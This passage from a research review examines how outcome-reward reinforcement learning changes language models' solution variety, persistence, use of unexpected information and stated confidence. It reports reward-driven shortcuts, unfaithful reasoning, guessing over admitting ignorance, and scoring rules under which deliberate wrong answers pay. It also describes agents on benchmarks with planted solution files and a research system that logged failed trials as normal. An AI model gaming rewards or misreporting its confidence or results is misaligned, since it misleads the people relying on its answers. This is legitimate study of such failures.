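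Outcome rewards had small average effects on the variety in meaning of OLMo-3's responses, ranging from a 7% loss to a 4% gain. The clearest loss was among correct solutions to simple mathematics problems. Karouzos and colleagues' measure would miss some losses because it excludes the chain of thought and does not count solution methods. In experiments that examined methods, RLVR made models abandon some ways of starting a solution and often reduced coverage on mathematics. Outcome rewards therefore mainly reduce the variety of ways a model solves a problem, while the sameness of chatbot stories and opinions comes mostly from imitation and preference training.

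## Whether training makes a model slower to abandon a failing approach

A model that starts every attempt with the same approach can still switch to another when that approach fails. Outcome rewards could make it slower to switch, because the familiar approach earns most of the rewards. But they could also make it quicker to switch, because when the familiar approach fails, only attempts that abandon it in time earn a reward.

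There is much less evidence on this question than on variety. Few studies compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and their results differ by task. In the most controlled experiment, training made models more likely to switch approaches when switching helped and less likely when it didn't, but only if they already switched fairly often before training.

### A lock that may have changed

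Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game in which they could calculate exactly when a player should switch tools. The player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest, and each obstacle comes with two tools. For the chest, these are a key, which is the usual tool, and a hammer. The key opens a normal lock 80% of the time, and the hammer never does. On a changed lock, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player can't tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or the lock has changed.

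Suppose 50 of every 1,000 locks have changed. The key always fails on those 50. It also fails once by bad luck on 190 of the 950 normal locks, twice in a row on 38, and three times in a row on about 8. After one failure, the chance that the lock has changed is therefore 50 out of 240, or 21%. In general, if a share ν of the locks has changed, the chance after k failures is

π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k].

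With one try left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). These are equal when π = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, so the player should switch to the hammer once π passes that threshold. The threshold is below one half because the key sometimes fails even on a normal lock.

| Failures so far | Chance the lock has changed | Chance the key wins | Chance the hammer wins |
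|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

The best policy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer. The team trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that instead switched with probability π(k). The models learned the same behavior. When choosing between the two tools, they picked the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The team then trained them using GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit.

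### Decisive rather than stubborn

After this training, the models chose the hammer less often after one failure (10%, down from 22%) and more often after two (77%, up from 56%). When 30% of locks had changed, the hammer was the better choice after one failure, and training raised the models' probability of choosing it from 67% to 84%. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible policy.

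Training made the models more likely to persist after the first failure and more likely to switch after the second, and both changes were improvements. A test after only one of these failures would have suggested that training simply made the models more stubborn or less so. However, the models' choices no longer matched the ideal belief, since they picked the hammer 77% of the time when the chance of a changed lock was 57%. The reward depended on winning, so it didn't encourage the models to keep their probabilities accurate.

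### When the model rarely tries the alternative

The result changed when the original games seldom showed a timely switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the games with ones in which the player kept using the key until it had failed four times, too late to win within the step limits. They varied the mix so that the switch after two failures ranged from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000.

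When the models began with a one in 23 chance of choosing the hammer, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch to it. When the chance was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. Training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. In these runs, outcome rewards strengthened the habit of using the key despite evidence against it.

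Learning was also close to all or nothing. The game had nine obstacles like the chest, each with its own usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of them. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs, and on some but not all in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned from its successes on other obstacles a general rule of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

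### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could estimate a run's chance of learning to switch before it began. They calculated the chance that each group of attempts would contain at least one successful switch, using the same method as pass@k, then added these chances over the whole run to get the expected number of such groups. The chance of learning to switch was one in ten when this number was about 10, one in two at about 35, and nine in ten at about 80.

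The number of successful attempts was a worse guide to whether a run would learn to switch. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch when each group had 4 attempts, but only one of ten did when each had 256, although the models found the hammer about equally often. With groups of 256, a run had only 400 problems. About 20 of those would have a changed lock, and about half of the 20 would leave enough steps to win after two failed tries. A run could therefore have only about 10 groups with a win, however many wins each contained. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raised that maximum to about 80, and all ten runs then learned to switch.

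GRPO's arithmetic does not fully support the paper's explanation that a second win adds little because the group already favors the hammer. In the version used here, which does not divide by the spread of rewards, a lone winner among 256 attempts has an advantage of 0.996, while two winners have 0.992 each, so the second win almost doubles the push towards the hammer. The case for counting groups rests mainly on the experiments, where this count predicted the outcome better than counts of attempts or distinct problems in all 13 training setups.

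A switch that is too rare to be learned with one amount of training may be learned with more. When the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions in the original games, 15 of 20 runs learned it after four or eight times as much training, and the prediction based on the count had been 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the original training to have an even chance of learning it. Some solutions that seem unreachable in the pass@k debate might also need only more training, although longer runs can make a model lose other solutions.

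The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. Lower learning rates raised the requirement two- to threefold, and the fitted formula failed to predict results for setups outside the range already tested. The models had at most 85 million parameters and read a synthetic language of 108 words and symbols. The team also tried OLMo-3-7B, but it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they could not continue its training on the game. On single decisions, the finished OLMo-3 model switched after one failure more readily than its base model did. That difference reflects every training stage after the base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

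*Where RL Breaks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary reasoning problems. Sampled attempts rarely succeed from some points in a solution, and failures at those points persisted throughout RLVR. Yet for nearly half of the questions with a failing attempt, another attempt by the same model was correct.

### Greedy choices in bandit tasks

Researchers have also studied persistence with bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown average payoffs. A greedy player always presses the button with the best results so far, and so may never try a better one.

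Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma2 models with ten buttons and 50 presses. The 2-billion-parameter model tried four buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried six or seven. The team also asked the largest model to follow upper confidence bound, a standard rule that gives extra credit to buttons with few presses. Its reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the greedy choice 58% of the time. The smallest model tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if the payoff was low.

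Reinforcement learning reduced both habits in the smallest model. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, then rose, ending 12% higher than before training. When its history contained at most ten repeats of one button, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. With more repeats, it still strongly favored that button. These results compare the same model before and after training, but the model received a reward after every press. That makes it easier to learn from a useful change of course than a single reward at the end would.

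Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, also rewarded every choice but saw greedy choices increase. Over 300 choices among five options, their Qwen2.5-7B model made the greedy choice 65% of the time before training and 92% afterwards. It chose the best option 63% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. But in 3 of 64 games, the trained model never chose the best option in the second half, which never happened before training. UCB failed this way equally often, so the failures may reflect the normal risk of settling on one option. A version rewarded for matching UCB's choices earned more on average but failed this way in six games.

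Before training, Gemma2 tried too few options, while Qwen made the greedy choice too rarely, in less than half of its first 50 turns, compared with 83% for UCB. Training moved both models towards choices that earned more, as it did in the locked-chest game.

### Agents before and after training

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models in text simulations of housework, science experiments and crafting, rewarding only the final outcome. Average success rose from 25% to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 74% for Qwen3-4B. The researchers also told the models to explore for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured what share of a preset list of places, objects and facts they discovered. Training reduced this share from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B.

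Much of the drop in the first model came from stopping early. In the science simulation, it averaged 63 steps before training and 7 afterwards. The model had never been trained to explore without a task, so this result does not show that it would persist with a failing plan. On failed tasks, which are more relevant, the task-trained model had a repeated-action rate of 63% and an error-recovery rate of zero, but Ye and colleagues compared it only with a model that they had also rewarded for exploring (25% and 20%). Without figures for the base model, we can't tell whether outcome rewards caused the repetition.

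*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a change in the other direction in a coding agent, comparing its work on the same programming tasks before and after reinforcement learning. In 30 pairs of attempts, an AI judge found more tool calls after training in 73% of pairs and a different solution strategy in 47%. On 100 tasks, the trained agent solved 18 that it had previously failed and failed one that it had previously solved. These results don't fit well with the idea that training generally makes agents more repetitive, although a difference in strategy between the old and new models doesn't show that the agent changed strategy within an attempt. In the search agent that Zhai and colleagues studied, training mostly shifted probability among search plans that the base model already used.

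### Overriding unusual instructions

A model can also persist with a familiar method when the problem rules it out. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. One puzzle changes the Fibonacci problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, by making the pair "permanently infertile". A reasoning model interpreted this to mean temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth.

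To separate failure to change approach from misreading, the team measured accuracy only on attempts whose early reasoning reflected the altered condition, as judged by a language model. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 74% with its reasoning mode off and 38% with it on. The corresponding scores were 80% and 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 70% and 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These comparisons switch a reasoning mode on and off in a finished model, so they do not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Long reasoning may itself be part of the cause. Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its score on altered competition problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered its score on the originals from 75% to 31%.

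A closer comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which Jang and colleagues describe as the same model trained with a binary reward for correct answers. After training, the score fell from 63% to 47% on altered AIME problems and from 56% to 51% on altered MATH500 problems. But this score excludes attempts that missed the changed condition, and the trained model missed it less often. Counting all attempts, accuracy fell from 51% to 43% on the AIME problems and rose from 38% to 41% on the MATH500 problems. The two sets contain only 34 and 50 problems, so this is weak evidence that outcome rewards increase rigidity. Jang and colleagues leave open which part of the training is responsible.

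### Other reasons for repeating a failure

Some repetition comes from how software records an agent's mistakes. An agent's history usually contains each failed command word for word, followed by the error message, and language models tend to copy text they have just seen. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six instruction-tuned models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four possible actions, the models gave the wrong one a 6% probability before it failed and a 54% probability after the failure appeared in their history. The command's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat the command didn't help, but replacing its text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. An agent that keeps retrying a failed command may therefore be copying its own history, however it was rewarded in training.

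Larger models can also be slow to adapt. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested four models with several interchangeable sets of tools, changing which set worked without warning them. When the change was to a set that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns, compared with 98% when nothing changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 80% to 39%. GPT-5.5 coped partly by calling several sets at once. An instruction to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure stopped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from leaving out the working set, but it helped Gemini only slightly and did not help MiMo-V2.5. The test did not include earlier versions of these models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made them slower or quicker to adapt.

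## Whether models use information they were not looking for

A model trained with an outcome reward gets credit for noticing something only if doing so changes its final answer. If a coding agent comes across a leaked password while fixing an unrelated bug, it earns the same reward whether or not it reports the password. Training tasks also rarely contain useful surprises. A model trained this way might become less likely to use information it was not looking for.

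This argument is plausible, but there is very little direct evidence for it. Experiments show that trained models often ignore useful information, but not that outcome rewards cause them to.

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, put part of the argument into a formula. They consider a model that picks passages from a long document before answering a question. If p is the probability of picking a passage, the reward raises that passage's logit at a rate of

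p(1 − p) × (average reward when the model picks it − average reward when it doesn't).

If the passage makes no difference to the answer, the rate is zero. The rate is also tiny when the passage helps only in combination with others. Suppose a question needs four passages, and the model picks each of them independently 20% of the time. It picks all of the other three in only 0.8% of attempts, so the rate for the fourth is 0.16 × 0.008, or about 0.0013. If the question needed only one passage, the rate would be 0.16, 125 times as high.

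The formula explains why a model might not learn to use information, but not why it would use information less than before. A rate of zero leaves the habit unchanged, so something else must weaken it. Investigating unexpected information might use up steps that the agent needs for its task, or behavior learned on tasks without surprises might carry over to tasks that have them.

### Complete solutions in plain view

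Engländer and colleagues tested agents on three benchmarks with planted solutions. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, a set of tasks involving simulated apps for things like email and payments, they added a command to the help text, described there as returning the complete solution.

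| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. Any command that referred to the solution counted as use, so opening the file was enough.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often failed tasks after ignoring the solution. On AppWorld, the command that would have revealed the solution appeared in 97.5% of runs, but the model called it in only 0.5% and completed the task in only 43%. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solution more often, planting the solution raised its success rate from 44.5% to 55.9%.

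Naming the solution file more clearly did not make gpt-oss-120b use it more often. On SWE-Bench, the model used a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8% of runs, and a file whose name included "solution to this specific task" and "read this first" in 7%. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference on Terminal-Bench, so making the model's choices more random would not solve the problem.

### Reasoning, prompts and tools

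When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it used the solution rose from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 1% to 17% on SWE-Bench. Part of the increase came from finding the solution more often, but on Terminal-Bench the model also used a larger share of the solutions it found, up from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, the third benchmark, the model almost never used the solution at any effort level.

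Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 23% of runs. Telling it to begin by exploring raised this to 29%, and telling it to investigate every file it found raised it to 37%. The team used the last prompt for its main Terminal-Bench results, so the 37% in the headline range comes from an agent explicitly told to investigate such files. The same prompt raised the success rate on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

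Engländer and colleagues compared SWE-Bench agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file editor. With the editor, gpt-oss-120b used 11% of the solutions it discovered instead of 18% in one agent framework, and 9% instead of 18% in another. The editor also improved task success, so an agent can get better at its task while making less use of unexpected information. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing instead of examining their surroundings.

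### Ignoring the solution or avoiding it

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents had a good reason to leave such a file alone, such as suspecting that a script labeled as the solution was a trap or that using it would be cheating. They had a language model read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery, and it found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious.

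In half of the Terminal-Bench runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution but did not use it, the model never mentioned the solution. In another 45%, it mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it. It stated a preference for its own approach in only 5%. The team checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found that the evidence it cited was correct. These results make deliberate avoidance unlikely but don't rule it out, because written reasoning can leave out part of what influences a model.

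The agents could use the solutions. When the team inserted a message as soon as an agent found a solution, to ask whether anything it had observed might be relevant, use rose from 37% to 53%. When the task included an instruction to find and run the file, use reached 95% and task success reached 82%.

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a system that runs research projects with little human help. A robot controller never touched its target object in 1,280 trials, yet every trial was logged as completing normally and the system did not detect the problem. This is an anecdote from practical use, and it does not show which stage of training was responsible.

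### What the fine-tuning comparison can show

Engländer and colleagues also tested whether training data affects models' use of planted solutions. They fine-tuned the model Command A Reasoning on two sets of tasks, one covering a broad range of terminal work and the other only AppWorld. The table shows results on AppWorld tasks with planted solutions.

| Training data | Used the solution, 1 attempt | Used it at least once in 10 | Task success, 1 attempt | Task success, 10 attempts |
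|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad terminal tasks | 6.3% | 41.5% | 34.5% | 69.0% |
| AppWorld only | 3.7% | 26.9% | 44.2% | 65.8% |

Narrowly trained models did better with one attempt, but over ten attempts, they used the solution less and succeeded slightly less often. The gap in use appeared in all three pairs of training runs.

On Terminal-Bench, narrow training seems to have affected exploration rather than the use of what the agent found. The broadly trained model used the solution in 50% of runs and the narrowly trained one in 41%, but the narrowly trained model also found it less often. Once they had found it, both models used it about 62–63% of the time.

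This fine-tuning was supervised, using sampled attempts that had passed a filter, so the comparison does not test outcome rewards. Engländer and colleagues only conjecture that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. They think tool outputs in training nearly always fit the agent's plan, so the model learns to look for specific information and act on it. They tried three kinds of supervised training to encourage models to use unexpected information, but none worked. One example was training with files that were removed and restored partway through a task.

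### Hazards left out under a narrow instruction

A narrow request can cause a similar omission without any change in training. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios as text. Each described a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and in nearly all cases when asked for all clinically significant findings.

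The size of the effect varied by model. When asked about nodules, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 48% of the dangerous findings and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 53%. In a smaller test of three flagship models, GPT-5 reported none of the dangerous findings, although only nine of its cases had usable pairs of answers. Claude Opus 4.8 reported most of them, even when told not to mention anything else.

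Shin found the same pattern with images. When GPT-4o was asked to count ribs, it never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto a lung, but it nearly always did when asked to describe everything.

Narrow questions produce short answers, which may be part of the explanation. In another test, answers to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request. With three questions about the nodule, answers became longer and Haiku's reporting rate rose from zero to 88%, but the OpenAI models' rate stayed at zero.

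These results show an effect of instructions, because the request changed while the model and scenario stayed the same. The models may have processed the dangerous finding and left it out because the request did not cover it. Training could still affect how a model responds to a narrow request, and Shin suggests that developers differ in how they weigh following instructions against reporting hazards. Training on preferences or instructions could explain that difference as easily as outcome rewards could. The scenarios came from templates, and language models judged the answers, so the percentages don't estimate how often hospital systems would miss something.

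### The opposite mistake

A model that acted on everything it saw would do badly too, because most unexpected information is irrelevant. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, such as one about someone's shoe size. Of the problems that models of the time could solve in their original form, at most 18% were still solved in all of their altered versions. This is a strict measure, since a single failure counted against the whole problem. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information improved their accuracy.

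More recent models still have this weakness. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading text to tasks from 11 datasets. Average scores fell by between 8% and 81%, depending on the model and the type of distraction. With misleading text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Its score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84 to 33 on one set of questions about supplied documents.

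The largest drop, 81%, is partly due to Lee and colleagues' use of a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. The small model with this drop scored just 0.8 on one dataset. With an ordinary average, its drop would have been about 45%.

Overlooking a useful file and trusting a useless one are opposite mistakes, and reducing one can increase the other. Telling models to ignore irrelevant material helped with Shi and colleagues' problems, while telling them to investigate everything helped with planted solutions. A fair test of training therefore has to measure both mistakes, because a model that used fewer planted solutions after training might have become either neglectful or more cautious about unexpected material in general.

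### Models before and after outcome rewards

A few experiments compare how well models use their input before and after reinforcement learning, but they mostly concern information that the task told the model to use. For LongRLVR, Chen and colleagues trained three models on questions about long documents, rewarding only the final answer. Scores on RULER-QA, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, rose from 62.8 to 67.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 65.0 to 66.9 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fell from 75.2 to 73.2 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

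These small changes fit the formula better than they fit widespread neglect, since the models soon stopped getting better at picking the right passages during training. With an additional reward for picking the right passages, the largest model reached 88.9.

Lee and colleagues also trained three models with outcome rewards on data containing distractions. The average score on tasks with distractions rose in eight of nine comparisons, although some gains were only about one point. Some of the improvement may reflect generally better problem-solving rather than better filtering.

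The averages also don't show a decline in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, on questions about supplied documents. Lee and colleagues tested it on three sets of these questions, each with three kinds of distraction. After training, it scored lower in seven of the nine comparisons, while all three of its competition mathematics scores rose. The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved in eight of the nine document comparisons. Outcome rewards can therefore improve a model's average while making it worse at using documents, but this didn't happen consistently.

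Findings on models that process images also conflict. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models attend more to the image while reasoning. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) found that attention to the image in the model's deep layers rose steadily during training. But *Visionary-R1* (2025) reports that GRPO often led a model to ignore the image and answer from patterns in the question. "Attention" here means the numerical weight that a model's layers give to parts of the input, and a higher weight on the image does not prove that the image affected the answer.

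Research on search agents gives more reason for concern. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that outcome-only training led a medical agent to take a shortcut, retrieving evidence but then ignoring it and guessing from memory. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that agents trained this way often reasoned unfaithfully even when their answers were right. An outcome reward could encourage this, just as it can encourage models to answer math problems from memory. However, these agents ignored evidence they had searched for, which is different from overlooking something unexpected.

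None of these experiments measured how often the same agent used unexpected information before and after training on outcome rewards alone. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, who built the locked-chest game, note a similar gap in recent work on agents whose prior knowledge conflicts with new evidence.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Engländer and colleagues point out that base models can't operate as agents, which makes it hard to tell whether later training suppressed their use of unexpected information. Researchers could still test the effect of outcome rewards by taking a model that already works as an agent, training a copy with outcome rewards on ordinary tasks, and comparing the copy with the original.

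The test tasks would need four variants, one with no unexpected information and three in which the unexpected information is helpful, irrelevant or misleading. The helpful information should be ordinary, such as a note that a software library has changed, rather than a complete solution, which an agent might treat as cheating. Some tasks could also contain a hazard that has no bearing on the answer, to test whether the agent reports things it is never rewarded for reporting.

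Training may change both where an agent looks and what it does with what it finds. To separate these effects, researchers could give the versions from before and after training the same recorded history up to the point where the information appears, then compare what they do next. They could also test whether hiding the information changes the probability of the agent's next action. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) uses such masking to measure whether an agent's actions depend on evidence it has retrieved.

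| Use of helpful information after training | Use of misleading information | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The agent neglects useful information |
| Falls | Falls | The agent is warier of anything unexpected |
| Rises | Falls | The agent is better at telling the two apart |
| Rises | Rises | The agent is more trusting |

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose an agent uses 45% of the helpful items it finds before training and 35% afterwards. Researchers would need about 370 independent discoveries from before training, and as many from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated runs on one task are not independent, so the test would need many different tasks. It would also need several training runs to rule out a chance result.

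Training two more copies of the model would help identify the cause. One would be trained to imitate successful attempts at the same tasks, to show whether any change came from outcome rewards or from practice on those tasks. The other would be trained with outcome rewards on tasks that sometimes contain useful unexpected information. If models neglect such information because it is rare in training, this copy should neglect it less.

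The second copy could learn from those surprises only if it sometimes used them from the start. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of use on Terminal-Bench, about 98% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one that used the planted information. At the model's rate on AppWorld, only about 4% would, so learning there would probably take far more training.

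## Confidence, guessing and admitting that a question cannot be answered

An outcome reward gives an agent no credit for reporting doubt, just as it gives none for reporting a hazard that has no bearing on its answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks, most of which give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

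When only correct final answers earn a reward, GRPO discourages models from admitting ignorance. Suppose a model writes "I don't know" in one of eight attempts at a question and guesses in the other seven, and one guess is right. The correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts, including "I don't know", get −0.38. If all the guesses are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the reward never makes "I don't know" more likely.

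If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns partial credit t, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than t. Subtracting L points for a wrong answer instead sets the threshold at L/(1 + L), so a three-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

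When only the final answer is rewarded, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether the model states 5% or 100% confidence in it. The reward therefore favors neither accurate nor exaggerated confidence, and any change in the confidence a model states is a side effect of training.

### Three measures of confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways researchers measure a model's confidence. They can calculate it from the probabilities of the tokens in a response, ask the model to state a number, or sample several responses and see how many agree. The results can differ widely. For example, a model might give the tokens of its answer a 99% probability, state 80% confidence, and reach that answer in six of ten attempts.

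Sharpening distorts token probabilities and agreement directly. Suppose a model answers one kind of question with A in 60% of attempts and B in 40%, and A is right 60% of the time, so agreement matches accuracy. If training on other problems sharpens the split to 95% A and 5% B, agreement overstates the chance that A is right by 35 percentage points, although the model has learned nothing new about these questions. Song, Kempe and Munos found this kind of spillover: training reduced the variety of answers even to problems the model had not solved.

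Token probabilities are also a weak measure of confidence when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model writes it. The answer's tokens then get probabilities close to 1. Damani and colleagues found that these probabilities gave a calibration error of 0.36 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

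Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, and its average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error still fell, from 0.31 to about 0.25 across five benchmarks, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. A separate measure of overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. This measure is supposed to count only the part of the calibration error where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it shouldn't be larger than the calibration error itself. Since 0.36 is larger than 0.25, the team must have scaled the measure differently from the formula they give.

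The model's stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the usual measure of this, fell from 0.61 to 0.53. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Uninformative confidence also explains why RLVR improved the calibration of Damani and colleagues' model on its training task but worsened it on others. After training, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers, which was 37% on the training task and 46% on the others, and AUROC was 0.50. A model that always claimed to be 100% sure would produce exactly these figures. The figures from before training imply an average stated confidence of about 93%, assuming the model was overconfident throughout. Calibration improved on the training task only because the model's accuracy rose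 closer to its stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues argue that outcome rewards inherently produce overconfidence, and offer a proof that the best possible policy always gives the same response to a given question. The proof shows only that such a policy is among the best, since any mix of correct responses earns the same reward. Overconfidence is therefore a common result of this training but not mathematically necessary. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that GRPO-style training worsened calibration in two small Qwen models, and that a modified objective prevented this while matching or exceeding GRPO's accuracy.

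### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues ask the model to state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, after its answer. They then subtract the squared error of that number, known as the Brier score, from the ordinary reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p gives

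average reward = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The table works through a 60% chance.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If a model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being right, its average reward is p². This increases with p, so the answer most likely to be right still gets the highest average reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36, and one with a 30% chance averages 0.09.

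The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked one or both relevant paragraphs. They also trained it on mathematics. For comparison, they trained a second model to predict whether the ordinary RLVR model's answers were right.

| Training task and method | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
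|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: confidence-scored reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLVR with second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
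| Mathematics: confidence-scored reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by one point. On unfamiliar tasks, it roughly halved the calibration error seen with RLVR, but the remaining error of 0.21 or 0.25 is large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty. That prompt lowered the ordinary RLVR model's error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

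Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence will help people decide which answers to check. A model that is right 70% of the time could state 70% confidence for every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell from this which answers are wrong. On mathematics, the confidence-scored model and the second model had the same calibration error, but the second model better separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67).

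### When deliberate errors earn more

Scoring confidence can backfire, because the easiest way to be well calibrated is to give an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues' reward gives such an answer zero and any honest attempt more. Some other scoring rules don't guarantee this.

The logarithmic score, another standard rule, adds log q to the reward when the answer is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong. These penalties have no lower limit. The table shows the average reward for a model that answers as well as it can and states its confidence honestly.

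| Reward for confidence | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Brier score, doubled | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

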